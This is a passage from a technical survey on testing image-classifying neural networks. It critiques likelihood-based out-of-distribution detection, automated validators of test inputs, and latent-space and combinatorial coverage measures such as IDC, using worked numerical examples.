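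$$\text{LR}(x) = L(x;\ \text{best code distribution for } x) - L(x;\ \text{trained encoder's code distribution})$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the log-likelihood of a dog picture rises from −8,000 to −7,990 and that of a house number rises from −7,000 to −6,900. The house number has the higher likelihood, but its regret is 100 and the dog's is only 10, so the house number stands out as foreign when the two are compared by regret.

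Likelihood separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUC of only 0.161, far worse than guessing, because it usually gave SVHN images the higher likelihood. Regret raised the AUC to 0.876. For FashionMNIST and MNIST, it raised the AUC from 0.165 to 0.999. The decoder has to stay fixed when regret is computed. Adjusting it along with the encoder lowered the AUC on SVHN to 0.195, since a whole VAE can be fitted to any single image, whether or not it resembles the training data.

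Regret was weaker on foreign images that resemble the training data. With a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, its AUC was only 0.69 for a set of scene photographs and 0.71 for celebrity faces. These images are closer than house numbers to the cases a tester cares about, because a test generator usually starts from a real image and changes it. Other repairs did worse on these VAEs. One that corrects for how well an image compresses had an AUC of 0.03 for random static, the plainest example of an invalid input. Xiao and colleagues also found that VAEs rebuild many foreign images surprisingly well, which counts against any validator that relies on poor rebuilding to detect invalid inputs.

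Researchers still report the failure with newer models. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) found it in flow models, the family that includes Glow, and found that partly trained models mostly detected foreign images better than fully trained ones. In *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025), SVHN images again had higher estimated likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images, and keeping only the CIFAR-10 images that a classifier got right reduced the overlap between the two sets' likelihoods. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists likelihood regret among five kinds of repair and criticises all of them for reducing a model's information to one number or a few.

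### Density depends on how the input is written down

All of these repairs assume that a better score would fix the problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that it would remain even if a model had learned the true density exactly, because density depends on the units in which an input is expressed. If a reversible function f converts x into new units, the density becomes:

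$$p_{\text{new}}(f(x)) = \frac{p(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

Re-encoding inputs with an invertible function lowers their density where the function spreads points apart and raises it where the function squeezes them together. For example, suppose an input is a single brightness x between 0 and 1 with density 2x, so that bright inputs are more common. A bright input of 0.9 has a density of 1.8, and a dark one of 0.1 has a density of 0.2. Recording x⁴ instead of x loses no information, but it divides the density by the derivative 4x³. The new density is 1/(2x²), which is about 0.6 for the bright input and 50 for the dark one. A rule that rejects low-density inputs would therefore reject the dark input before the change and the bright one after it.

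They also show a stronger, more general result. Under weak conditions, a reversible change of coordinates can make any distribution perfectly uniform. Every input then has the same density, so neither a density threshold nor the typicality test can single out any input. They conclude that such tests depend on hidden assumptions and that testers should state what they count as an outlier.

The probability of a region doesn't change with the units. In the example, 4% of inputs have a brightness below 0.2, however a tester records brightness. The objection therefore doesn't apply to the operational failure rate or to the shares of day and night images in a test set. Digital images also take a finite number of values, so each one has a true probability whatever its units, and Le Lan and Dinh restrict their argument to continuous inputs. But units are not the whole explanation, because the VAE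 that Xiao and colleagues trained assigns probabilities to the 256 separate brightness values and still gave higher probabilities to house numbers.

*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) identifies one of the hidden assumptions, that foreign inputs are spread uniformly over the space, and proves that likelihood is the best possible detector when this holds. In pixel space, uniformly spread images are static, which likelihood detected perfectly in the CIFAR-10 experiment. Images of house numbers are not spread uniformly, so the proof does not cover them.

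Recent work therefore estimates the density of learned features instead of pixels. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) applied diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into data in many small steps, to the features that a previously trained network extracts from each image. Likelihood then performed about as well as the leading out-of-distribution detectors.

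This approach needs good features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. A standard distance measure on its features detected the dogs with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs. The same objection applies to surprise adequacy.

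### Do people agree with the validators?

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, compared automatic and human judgements of whether test inputs are valid. They call an input valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the network's domain. Five generators, including DeepXplore and DLFuzz, made images intended to make a network err, using MNIST, SVHN and ImageNet. Two of the 220 participants judged each image, and the researchers dropped the images on which the two disagreed.

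The researchers tested two VAE-based validators, the one by Dola and colleagues and SelfOracle, which needs no unrelated dataset. SelfOracle fits a curve to the VAE's reconstruction errors on the training data and sets the threshold to reject a chosen small share of that data, here 0.01%. The validators agreed with people 78% of the time on average, which the researchers call a good match.

The detailed counts are less encouraging. They cover 914 images, of which people judged 819 valid and 95 invalid.

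| Validator | Valid images it rejected | Invalid images it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Dola and colleagues | 216 of 819 | 55 of 95 |
| SelfOracle | 107 of 819 | 66 of 95 |

Both validators accepted more than half of the invalid images. Accepting every image would have matched people's judgments on 90% of the 914 images, more often than either validator did.

On MNIST, people recognised every DLFuzz image as a digit, but the validator of Dola and colleagues accepted only 37% of them. MNIST digits have pure black backgrounds, and the validator rejected images with even a little grey noise behind the digit. Many of the inputs in the original 42% may therefore have been legible. On ImageNet, by contrast, neither validator rejected anything. A VAE trained on such varied photographs learns so many small features that it can rebuild almost any picture, including patchworks that people did not recognise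 as real objects.

Some rejections of legible images may still be right. If a scanner always delivers digits on clean black backgrounds, a digit on a grey background won't occur in operation. Rejecting it would be a mistake if customers send photographs from their phones, because grey backgrounds will then be common. Legibility and similarity to the training data are both proxies for whether an input could occur in operation, and they can conflict.

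Riccio and Tonella also found that a valid image doesn't always keep its label. Sinvad generates images by making small random changes to an image's latent code. People judged 90% of its SVHN house-number images valid, but only 9% of those valid images still showed the original digit. If Sinvad turns a 5 into an image that people read as a 1, and the network also classifies it as a 1, Sinvad records an error although the network is right. Across all five generators, only 38% of the valid SVHN images kept their label, so a generator can report far too many errors even after a perfect validity check.

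### Newer generators and validators

Better generative models make more convincing test images, at least on complex data. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) applied the same search procedure to VAEs, diffusion models and generative adversarial networks (GANs), which pit an image generator against a second network trained to detect fakes. The search altered latent codes until a classifier erred, and 364 people judged the resulting images. VAEs were good enough for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet the diffusion models produced up to 80% more images that were valid and kept their label.

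Automatic screening can still let many invalid images through. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) generated images with a GAN and screened them by the classifier's confidence and by similarity to the unaltered image. People then judged 44% to 100% of the images that passed to be valid, depending on the dataset and settings, though each figure seems to be based on only 25 images.

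The main setting was *truncation*, which pulls each latent code w towards the average code w̄:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w})$$

Setting ψ to 1 changes nothing, and smaller values give more ordinary images. On MNIST, lowering ψ from 1 to 0.6 raised the confirmed share from 44% to 80%, but the confirmed images became more alike, with their average perceptual distance falling from 0.194 to 0.152. A generator that stays close to the average makes fewer invalid images and probably also fewer of the rare valid ones.

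*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) involves people in validating test images. The industrial partner checks power-grid equipment for defects and wanted to know whether a system trained in South Korea would work in Canadian weather, so it used a diffusion model to add rain, fog and snow to 847 photographs. Outside assessors and the company's experts labelled the altered images, and only 54% counted as valid. Some of the invalid images had whiteouts that hid the equipment, and others had snowflakes in absurd places.

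The HiL-TV method compares each altered image with its original on 13 measures, including a VAE's reconstruction error. A simple classifier learns from a hand-labelled sample which combinations of measures indicate a valid image. When its confidence is too low, a person labels some of the doubtful images and the classifier trains again. On the power-grid images, HiL-TV reached 96% accuracy with people labelling 19.5% of the set, and 99% with 43%. These accuracy figures include the hand-labelled images, which are correct by definition, so at the 96% level the classifier alone was right about 95% of the time. On altered CIFAR-10 images, 96% accuracy required people to label almost half. With equal amounts of labelling, HiL-TV was clearly more accurate than a threshold on the VAE's reconstruction error.

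Other test generators combine several judges. *XMutant* (2025) uses SelfOracle and human assessors for images, and ChatGPT for film reviews, which judges each review five times because its answers vary. Guo and colleagues found both automatic and manual checks in recent coverage studies, and the automatic ones include simple distances between a new input and the one it came from. Such a distance, like HiL-TV's measures, needs an original for comparison, so it can't be used on an image that a model generated without one. The group behind the 2021 validator later developed input distribution coverage (IDC), which applies a filter of the same kind before measuring coverage in a latent space. None of these checks estimates how often an input would occur in operation. The power-grid company can use HiL-TV to find which snowy images are fit for testing, but it needs weather records to know how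 many to include.

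## How is coverage measured in a learned latent space?

A validity filter checks whether an image belongs in a test set, but it doesn't measure how much of the valid region the set reaches. To measure that, a tester can divide a VAE's latent space into regions that represent different kinds of valid input. Every image has a position in the space, so the tester can count the regions that the tests reach. The count doesn't depend on the network under test, so engineers can retrain or replace the network without measuring coverage again, whereas they would have to remeasure neuron coverage.

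Byun and Rayadurgam (2020), in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, proposed the first measure of this kind, *manifold combination coverage*. They trained a VAE with eight latent dimensions on MNIST digits and cut each dimension into three sections of equal probability under a normal distribution. If one dimension encoded stroke thickness, its sections would be thin, medium and thick. Each image falls into one section of every dimension, which gives 3^8 = 6,561 possible combinations. The score is the share of these combinations that at least one test reaches.

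In EMNIST, a larger collection with 28,000 images of each digit, the images of any single digit reached between 14% and 30% of the combinations, and all ten digits together reached 83.6%. Neuron coverage was between 73.3% and 73.5% in every case, so it could not distinguish a test set of only 1s from a set with all the digits.

The score depends on the VAE as well as on the tests. If the codes followed the bell curve exactly, each combination would contain about nine of MNIST's 60,000 training images, and almost no combination would be empty. But the training images reached only 88.8% of the combinations, so the VAE had learned the assumed distribution imperfectly.

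Counting full combinations becomes impractical with more dimensions or finer sections. Each image covers one combination, and nine dimensions with 20 sections each have 20^9, or 512 billion, combinations, so a test set of 10,000 images can cover at most 0.000002% of them. A VAE for CIFAR-10 photographs may use 63 dimensions, which gives about 9 × 10^81 combinations with 20 sections each. Byun and Rayadurgam called their choice of eight dimensions and three sections arbitrary, and suggested counting combinations of only a few dimensions at a time.

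### Input Distribution Coverage, step by step

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, developed that suggestion into a full procedure, known as IDC. (A neuron criterion from *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (2020) has the same abbreviation.) It has seven steps:

1. Remove invalid images with an out-of-distribution detector, in most cases likelihood regret. A VAE's encoder assigns a code to any image, even static, so an invalid image would otherwise count as covering something.
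2. Encode each remaining image. The encoder gives a mean and a standard deviation for each dimension, and IDC uses the means as the image's coordinates.
3. Drop the *noise dimensions*, which the VAE has not used.
4. Ignore codes that lie outside a shell around the centre of the latent space. The shell holds a chosen share of the bell curve's probability, the *target density*.
5. Cut each remaining dimension into intervals of equal probability.
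6. Count the combinations of intervals, for any t dimensions, that occur in at least one test.
7. Divide by the number of combinations that are feasible, meaning that some point in the shell has them.

Noise dimensions arise when a VAE has more dimensions than it needs. The encoder then gives every image a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1 in the spare dimension, whatever the image shows. Dola and colleagues detect this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's output and the standard bell curve:

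$$\text{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

An unused dimension has a KL divergence from the prior of about 0. If an image has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in some dimension, its divergence there is 2.9. Dola and colleagues drop a dimension if its average divergence is below 0.01. One of their VAEs for FashionMNIST had 16 dimensions and used only four. If they had counted the other 12, nearly all images would have fallen into the middle intervals of those dimensions, and no test set could have covered the other intervals.

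The shell is the latent-space version of the typical set. A point drawn from a normal distribution in several dimensions is seldom very close to the centre or very far from it. With five dimensions and a target density of 0.9999, the shell extends from 0.25 to 5.22 from the centre, and about one draw in 10,000 falls outside it.

Dola and colleagues give a small example using dSprites, a collection of images that each show one white shape on a black background. They start with four test images, and the filter removes one, which is completely black. The VAE has ten latent dimensions. Five are noise, and each of the other five has four intervals. With t = 1, each interval is one item to cover, so there are 5 × 4 = 20 items. The three remaining images cover 11 of them, or 55%. The researchers then chose two latent codes that together cover the nine missing intervals and decoded them into two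 new images, which raised coverage to 100%.

Coverage of pairs is measured the same way. Suppose the latent space has three dimensions, each divided into four equal-probability intervals with edges at −0.67, 0 and 0.67. An image with the code (−1.2, 0.3, 0.9) falls in intervals 1, 3 and 4, so it covers three pairs, one for each choice of two dimensions. A second image with the code (−0.9, 0.1, −0.2) falls in intervals 1, 3 and 2. It repeats the pair for the first two dimensions and adds two new pairs. Together the images cover 5 of the 3 × 16 = 48 pairs, or 10.4%.

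### What the percentage means

In most of their experiments Dola and colleagues used 20 intervals and t = 3. One of their MNIST VAEs has nine useful dimensions. There are 84 ways to choose three of them, and each choice has 20³ = 8,000 combinations of intervals:

$$\binom{9}{3} \times 20^3 = 84 \times 8{,}000 = 672{,}000$$

All of these combinations are feasible. The outermost of the 20 intervals begins at 1.645, so even the most extreme combination of three includes a point only √3 × 1.645 = 2.85 from the centre. The shell's outer radius in nine dimensions is about 6, and the other six coordinates can take values that put the point beyond the inner radius. At these settings, the shell excludes a few extreme codes but does not change the denominator. It would have more effect on combinations of many dimensions.

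Each image covers 84 of the 672,000 combinations, one for each choice of three dimensions, so no set of fewer than 8,000 images can reach 100%. If the tests reach m_j of the 8,000 combinations for choice j, the score is:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{84} m_j}{84 \times 8{,}000} = \frac{1}{84} \sum_{j=1}^{84} \frac{m_j}{8{,}000}$$

An image has a 1 in 20 chance of falling in any given interval. If the dimensions are independent, it has a 1 in 8,000 chance of falling in any given combination of three intervals, one from each of three dimensions. The fraction m_j/8,000 is therefore the total probability of the combinations that the tests have reached, and 3-way coverage is the average of this probability over all choices of three dimensions. Neuron coverage and surprise coverage can't be interpreted this way, because nobody knows how probable their items are.

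The coverage score is a probability under the VAE's bell curve, which represents the training data, not the inputs met in operation. It is also calculated over three latent dimensions at a time. At a score of 71%, a new image drawn from the bell curve would on average share 60 of its 84 three-dimension combinations with earlier tests, and the other 24 would be untested. This doesn't mean that 71% of new images resemble a test.

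Random sampling gives a baseline. A single draw misses a given combination with probability 1 − 1/8,000, and n draws all miss it with that probability raised to the power n. So the expected coverage is:

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{8{,}000}\right)^{n}$$

| Random draws | Expected 3-way coverage |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12% |
| 5,000 | 46% |
| 10,000 | 71% |
| 20,000 | 92% |

The formula doesn't include the number of dimensions, so the baseline is the same for a VAE with four dimensions and one with 63. The baseline is also the highest possible expected coverage, because when codes fall in some combinations more often than in others, more images repeat combinations that are already covered. On average, 10,000 independently drawn images can cover at most 71%.

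In experiments by Dola and colleagues, MNIST's 10,000 test images covered 59.3% of the combinations, and FashionMNIST's covered 57.0%. An ideal random sample of that size would miss almost three in ten, and much of the remaining gap probably arises because the VAE's codes don't quite follow the bell curve, so these scores don't necessarily mean that the images were badly chosen.

### Does IDC respond to variety or to size?

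Larger test sets reach more combinations whatever they contain, so Dola and colleagues set out to separate the effect of variety from that of size. They used dSprites because its 737,280 images combine five known features: 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions, and 32 vertical positions. They set aside a tenth of the images as a test set and trained each of three VAE designs ten times. They divided each latent dimension into ten intervals. Five dimensions form 10 groups of three, and each group has 1,000 combinations of intervals, for a total of 10,000.

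One comparison started with the test images of two of the six sizes, which had a median coverage of 60.64%. Adding 12,288 images of a third size raised this to 70.93%. Adding 221,212 more images of the original two sizes instead, 18 times as many, raised it only to 63.16%.

These figures are close to what the structure of the measure implies. There are ten ways to choose three of the five dimensions, and each dimension appears in six of them. Suppose a single dimension encodes size, and images of two sizes out of six fill a third of its range. The four choices without that dimension can be fully covered, and the other six can be one-third covered, so coverage is (4 + 6 × 1/3)/10 = 60%. With three sizes, which fill half the range, it is (4 + 6 × 1/2)/10 = 70%.

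Across all the features, new kinds of image raised coverage more than the larger number of familiar ones in 585 of 750 comparisons. The difference was highly significant for shape, size and both positions, but not significant for orientation (p = 0.99). Dola and colleagues think this is because a square looks the same after every quarter turn and an ellipse after every half turn, so many images with a "new" orientation are identical to old ones. Because IDC measures visible differences, it may leave out some that a tester would count when listing features by name.

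Size hardly mattered in this experiment because the starting set already filled most of the combinations that those two sizes could reach. It had 24,576 images for the 1,000 combinations in each choice of three dimensions, or about 25 per combination. Size matters a great deal at the settings of the later experiments, where 20 intervals and 10,000 images give only 1.25 images per combination.

This weakens two of the other results. In the first, Dola and colleagues split FashionMNIST's test set into footwear and bags (4,000 images) and clothes (6,000). The mutation score was 100% for the whole set and still 92% and 81% for the two parts, while IDC fell from 57.0% to 25.2% and 36.7%. They concluded that IDC is far more sensitive to missing features. But by the random baseline, ideal samples of 4,000 and 6,000 images would score 45% and 26% lower than one of 10,000 because they are smaller.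 IDC actually fell by 56% and 36% in relative terms, so sample size can explain roughly three-quarters of the effect.

In the second, they added images generated with DeepXplore, DLFuzz and several kinds of change from DeepTest to the standard test sets in batches of 1,000, and filtered out the invalid ones. They counted a rise of at least 1% per batch as non-trivial. IDC fell short of this in five of 25 cases, compared with eight for distance-based surprise coverage and 19 for strong neuron activation coverage. But 1,000 ordinary random draws would raise an ideal IDC score by 3.4 percentage points in the first batch and by 1.2 in the ninth, so a batch can pass the 1% mark without containing anything unusual. IDC may have done better mainly because it was further from full than the other scores.

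### A correlation that is nearly automatic

Dola and colleagues also report that IDC correlates with the number of faults a test set finds, with coefficients between 0.99 and 1 for every network and VAE. These coefficients are much less impressive given how the researchers built the test sets, but in 2026 Kim and colleagues still described IDC as strongly correlated with fault detection.

For each latent dimension, they made a sequence of 20 test sets. The first contained all the test images in the dimension's first interval, the second added those in the second interval, and so on until the last contained the whole collection. Because each set includes all the earlier ones, neither coverage nor the number of images the network gets wrong can fall from one set to the next.

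The reported coefficient is Spearman's, which compares only the order of the values. If coverage and the number of errors both rise at every step, the coefficient is exactly 1, whether the errors go 5, 6, 7 or 5, 6, 700. Neuron coverage, or even the number of images containing a 7, would score about as high if it also kept rising.

If all the errors had been in a few intervals, the error count would have stopped rising for part of the sequence. Dola and colleagues saw no such plateau and concluded that errors are spread across the latent space. However, the least accurate of their three digit networks got about 212 of the 10,000 images wrong, an average of ten or eleven per interval, so almost every step would have added some errors if they were scattered at random. The absence of a plateau is consistent with errors being unrelated to the coordinate.

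The study repeated the exercise on ImageNet, using a VAE with 33 dimensions, and obtained a coefficient of 1. This shows that the calculation works on large collections of photographs, but the sets were nested there too, and the study counted wrong answers rather than distinct faults.

### What TEASMA found

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues drew random subsets to avoid nested sets and, following Aghababaeyan and colleagues, counted each cluster of similar errors as a fault. Their TEASMA procedure predicts the share of faults that a test set will detect, without anyone having to label the new images first. It works with both IDC and surprise coverage.

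The procedure estimates a network's faults from its errors on the training data. It then draws 300 random subsets of the training data, all the same size, and repeats this with other sizes until the subsets range from containing almost none of the faults to almost all of them. It fits several curves that relate the subsets' coverage to their share of faults and keeps the best one. A tester can then measure the coverage of a new set and use the curve to predict its share of faults, with a 95% interval.

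On the training subsets, IDC had a Spearman correlation of 0.99 or 1 with the share of faults in all eight combinations of network and image collection. But the subsets varied in size, and increasing the size raises both IDC and the share of faults. The likelihood version of surprise coverage had equally high correlations on the same subsets, even though it failed to predict faults in new test sets, so a correlation of 0.99 is evidently easy to get when sets differ in size.

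As with surprise coverage, the shape of the curve differed between networks. For three of the eight combinations the best fit was a straight line, with different slopes, and for the rest it was a curve or a series of steps. The same IDC score can therefore correspond to different shares of faults for different networks. This is because the score depends only on the images, so two networks tested on the same set get identical coverage even if one has ten faults and the other has a thousand.

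The fitted curves predicted new test sets moderately well. The predicted and actual shares of faults lay close to a straight line in every case, but the actual share was higher than predicted, with slopes from 1.10 to 1.62. The typical error averaged 18 percentage points, ranging from 6 for a network that reads house numbers to 25 for a network that classifies CIFAR-10 images. That is about as accurate as distance-based surprise coverage but only half as accurate as the mutation score.

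Abbasishahkoo and colleagues attribute the underestimates to images that the network gets right, which raise IDC as much as other images but reveal no faults. Networks make fewer errors on their training data, so a training subset has more of these images than a test subset with the same coverage. The curve learned on the training data therefore predicts too few faults for the test subset. The researchers recommend the mutation score for critical systems but suggest IDC where speed matters more, because the whole procedure ran about eight times faster with it.

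### Test sets of equal size

To find out whether covering the latent space helps to find errors, a tester has to compare test sets of the same size. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl made this comparison in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, using a revised version of manifold combination coverage. They used seven dimensions with five or six intervals each, which gives 78,125 or 279,936 full combinations. They set the intervals so that each held an equal share of the training images. This corrects for latent codes that aren't normally distributed within a dimension, but not for dependence between dimensions.

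For each of three tasks, they assembled a large pool of images, including corrupted ones for digits and photographs. They went through the pool in random order, kept an image only if it reached a new combination, and stopped at 10,000. Three networks per task then processed the chosen images.

| Task | Errors among randomly chosen images | Errors among images chosen for coverage |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 11% to 12% | 7% to 8% |
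| CIFAR-10 photographs | about 11% | 11% to 12% |
| Steering from road images | 16% to 17% | 31% to 65% |

Seeking coverage found fewer errors on digits, made no difference on photographs, and found two to four times as many errors on the driving task. Byun and colleagues point out that the driving pool, unlike the others, came from different conditions than the training data. They think criteria that reward novelty do well in that case. Their explanation is reasonable, but it rests on a single task, and the size of the gain also depended on the number of intervals.

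On driving images, selection by latent coverage also brought the spread of steering angles in the test set closer to that in the training data. Byun and colleagues scored the match on a scale where 1 means identical. Random selection scored 0.64, because the pool itself was skewed, and selection by latent coverage scored 0.76 to 0.81. Keeping only one image from each combination reduces the share of road types that are overrepresented in the pool. If the training data match operation, a set chosen this way can be more representative than the pool it came from. The method made no improvement on digits and photographs, where the pools were already balanced.

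Choosing the images a network is least certain about found many more errors than any coverage criterion did, for instance 43% on one of the photograph networks. But this method ranks images and doesn't measure a test set, and the sets it picked were mostly less balanced.

### How much depends on the VAE and the settings

Two teams can measure the same test set with IDC and get different scores because they trained different VAEs. Dola and colleagues compared four VAEs for each of three image collections, using random samples of 1,000 to 10,000 test images. The highest coverage always came from a two-stage VAE, in which a second VAE brings the codes of the first closer to the bell curve. The two-stage VAEs' codes were also the closest to the bell curve, at a distance of 0.016 for CIFAR-10 compared with 0.09 to 0.14 for the other VAEs.

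The researchers describe the two-stage versions as more sensitive and recommend choosing VAEs by this distance. The ceiling on random coverage explains the pattern more simply. When the codes are closer to the bell curve, they fill the combinations more evenly, and an ordinary sample comes closer to 71% coverage. A high score may therefore reflect a well-fitted VAE as much as a good test set.

The number of combinations to cover also depended on the VAE. The VAEs for CIFAR-10 had 11, 11, 25 and 63 useful dimensions. With 20 intervals per dimension, 11 dimensions give 1.3 million three-way combinations and 63 dimensions give 318 million. Retraining the same design had much less effect, at least on dSprites, where ten repetitions gave similar results.

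The settings have an even larger effect on the score than the VAE does. The same 10,000 random draws from a perfect bell curve can score almost anything:

| Intervals per dimension | Dimensions combined (t) | Combinations per choice of dimensions | Expected coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 400 | 100% |
| 10 | 3 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 20 | 3 | 8,000 | 71% |
| 25 | 3 | 15,625 | 47% |
| 20 | 4 | 160,000 | 6% |

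Dola and colleagues chose their settings partly for convenience in their experiments. Pairs filled up too early, so they moved to triples (t = 3). They then tried 5 to 25 intervals and chose 20, which kept every standard test set below 80% coverage and left room for later tests to raise the score. They present this as one demanding configuration among many and leave the best choice to future work. A tester therefore can't use an IDC score to decide when to stop testing without comparing it with the score a random sample of the same size would reach at the same settings.

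The choice of filter in the first step also affects the result. Of 2,000 generated CIFAR-10 images, likelihood regret accepted 1,686, a method that corrects for image complexity accepted 1,845, and ODIN, which uses a classifier's confidence, accepted 1,628. The same image can therefore add coverage for a team using one filter but not for a team using another. In practice, running time may decide which filter a team uses. Likelihood regret retrains the encoder for every image and took over two hours for 10,000 digits, more than 99% of IDC's running time. Using ODIN instead cut the total time for CIFAR-10 from about three hours to 15 minutes.

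Equal-probability intervals also have a drawback, because they are narrow where images are common and very wide where images are rare. With 20 intervals, all values above 1.645 fall into one interval, so a slightly slanted digit and an extremely slanted one may count as the same item. In that case, adding the second to the test set does not raise IDC.

Researchers have since used latent spaces more to generate tests than to evaluate them. Guo and colleagues describe CIT4DNN, which chooses combinations of latent regions and then generates matching images. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) replaces the ordinary VAE with one that encodes images as discrete codes, which works better on complex data. A partition based on the normal distribution cannot be applied directly to these codes.

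A missing combination is a set of coordinates, and the tester has to find out what it represents. Byun and colleagues decoded some of the empty regions in a VAE's two-dimensional latent space. They had deliberately left all the 2s and 6s out of the tests, and some of the decoded images were 2s and 6s. Another was a 0 in a style that the tests lacked. Some latent spaces are harder to interpret. Dola and colleagues could see that their MNIST VAE had learned the slant of the digits, but their FashionMNIST VAEs had no dimension that a person could name.

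## How is coverage measured with named features or distances between inputs?

Testers can choose named dimensions first and then measure them on every image. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) did this for handwritten digits and for roads in a driving simulator.

For the digits, three of the researchers looked at 30 images, noted what varied between them and scored each feature from −2 to 2. They settled on four features and then scored another 600 images. So that software could score later images without human help, they tried several formulas for each feature and kept the one that agreed best with their own scores.

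| Feature | Formula | Correlation with people's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Discontinuity (gaps in the line) | Total distance between separate sections of the digit | 0.90 |
| Boldness | Number of light pixels | 0.67 |
| Rotation | Slope of a line fitted through the digit's pixels | 0.43 |
| Smoothness | Average angle of the digit's curves | 0.05 |

They dropped smoothness, on which the people had agreed only 66% of the time. They kept rotation, but its correlation was 0.43, so the formula will class some digits that look upright to a person as left-leaning.

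A *feature map* is a grid with one feature along each side. DeepHyperion divides each feature into up to 25 steps, so the grid has up to 625 cells, and every image belongs in one of them. Coverage is the number of cells that contain at least one test. Calculating a percentage would require knowing how many cells valid digits can reach, and Zohdinasab and colleagues report only the count.

If the ends of each range are set at the most extreme values that any of the compared tools produced, a single unusual test can lower the count of filled cells. Suppose four images of digits have 100, 120, 140 and 160 light pixels, and the range between 100 and 160 is divided into four equal cells. Each image fills its own cell. A fifth image with 400 light pixels stretches the range, so the first four all fall into the bottom cell and the number of filled cells drops from four to two. Fixing the range before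 testing begins prevents this.

### Generating tests to fill the map

DeepHyperion also makes new tests. It converts real digits into curves, picks a filled cell at random, slightly bends the curves of that cell's image, and assigns the new image to a cell. Each cell keeps only the image that came closest to causing an error, or that caused the clearest one. This spreads the search across the map instead of concentrating it on one easy kind of error.

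In one-hour runs that started from pictures of 5s, DeepHyperion found an average of 7,292 misclassified images with the map of rotation and boldness. DLFuzz found 111, and DeepJanus, which looks for pairs of similar inputs that a network treats differently, found 43. DeepHyperion also filled more cells than the other tools for every pair of features, but that comparison favours it because only DeepHyperion searched for cells defined by those features.

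The map can also show developers where a network is weak. For each cell, Zohdinasab and colleagues calculated the share of generated images that the network misclassified, and thin, left-leaning 5s were very likely to be misclassified. This share doesn't measure how often the network would fail on such digits in operation, because the search keeps altering images that already nearly fool the network. Some of the failures may also not be the network's fault, since the researchers note that a bold 5 can close into a loop and look like a 6 or a 9.

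### Combinations of attributes

Maps become impractical with many features, so testers often count t-way combinations instead. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define the coverage of a dataset D as:

$$\text{CC}_t(D) = \frac{|D_t|}{|U_t|}$$

D_t is the set of t-way combinations that occur in the data, and U_t is the set of all valid ones. Here are five made-up digit images with three attributes.

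| Image | Stroke | Slant | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | thin | left | broken |
| 2 | medium | upright | continuous |
| 3 | medium | upright | continuous |
| 4 | bold | right | continuous |
| 5 | thin | right | continuous |

All eight feature values occur, so 1-way coverage is 100%. There are 9 possible pairs of stroke and slant values, 6 of stroke and line, and 6 of slant and line. The images include 11 of these 21 pairs, so 2-way coverage is 52%. They include 4 of the 18 complete combinations, or 22%. Image 3 does not raise any of these scores.

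Some combinations may be impossible. If bold strokes always close the gaps in a line, no digit can be both bold and broken, and the tester should remove that pair from the total. The 2-way score is then 11 of 20, or 55%. Nine well-chosen images would cover all 20 pairs. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example with four attributes and 34 valid combinations, where nine tests also cover every valid pair.

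The meaning of 100% coverage depends on how the tester splits up the attributes. *M³-Test* (2026) discusses this for models that answer questions about pictures, where a tester can alter both the picture and the question. Suppose each can be changed in four ways, at three strengths. If "picture change" is one attribute with 12 values and "question change" is another, covering every pair of values takes 144 tests. If kind and strength are separate attributes, 16 tests can cover every pair, but most of the 144 combinations are never tested. *M³-Test* therefore evaluates a test set by the failures it exposes as well as by its input coverage.

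### Do missing combinations predict errors?

Cody and colleagues trained a network on upright digits and tested it on digits rotated by 15 to 90 degrees. They gave each image four attributes: the digit, whether its shape has a closed loop, its brightness in four bands, and its position in the latent space of an autoencoder, which they divided into 25 regions. They then compared datasets by *set-difference coverage*, the share of combinations in one dataset that are missing from another:

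$$\text{SDCC}_t(D_T, D_S) = \frac{|D_{T,t} \setminus D_{S,t}|}{|D_{T,t}|}$$

If the tests contain 200 pairs and 30 of them never occur in the training data, the value is 15%.

At every angle, the network did worse on images with at least one pair that was missing from the upright digits. Its accuracy was 81% on those images and 96% on the rest at 15 degrees, and 18% and 49% at 45 degrees. New combinations can therefore help a tester find difficult images.

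However, the attributes failed to detect most of the loss in accuracy. At 90 degrees, 6,848 of the 10,000 images had only familiar pairs, and the network got just 21% of them right. The share of rotated pairs missing from the upright data stayed between 5% and 10% at all angles, while accuracy fell from 95% to 17%. The share of upright pairs missing from the rotated data did rise steadily, from 4% to 28%. Cody and colleagues emphasise this second share, but a tester would more naturally watch the first.

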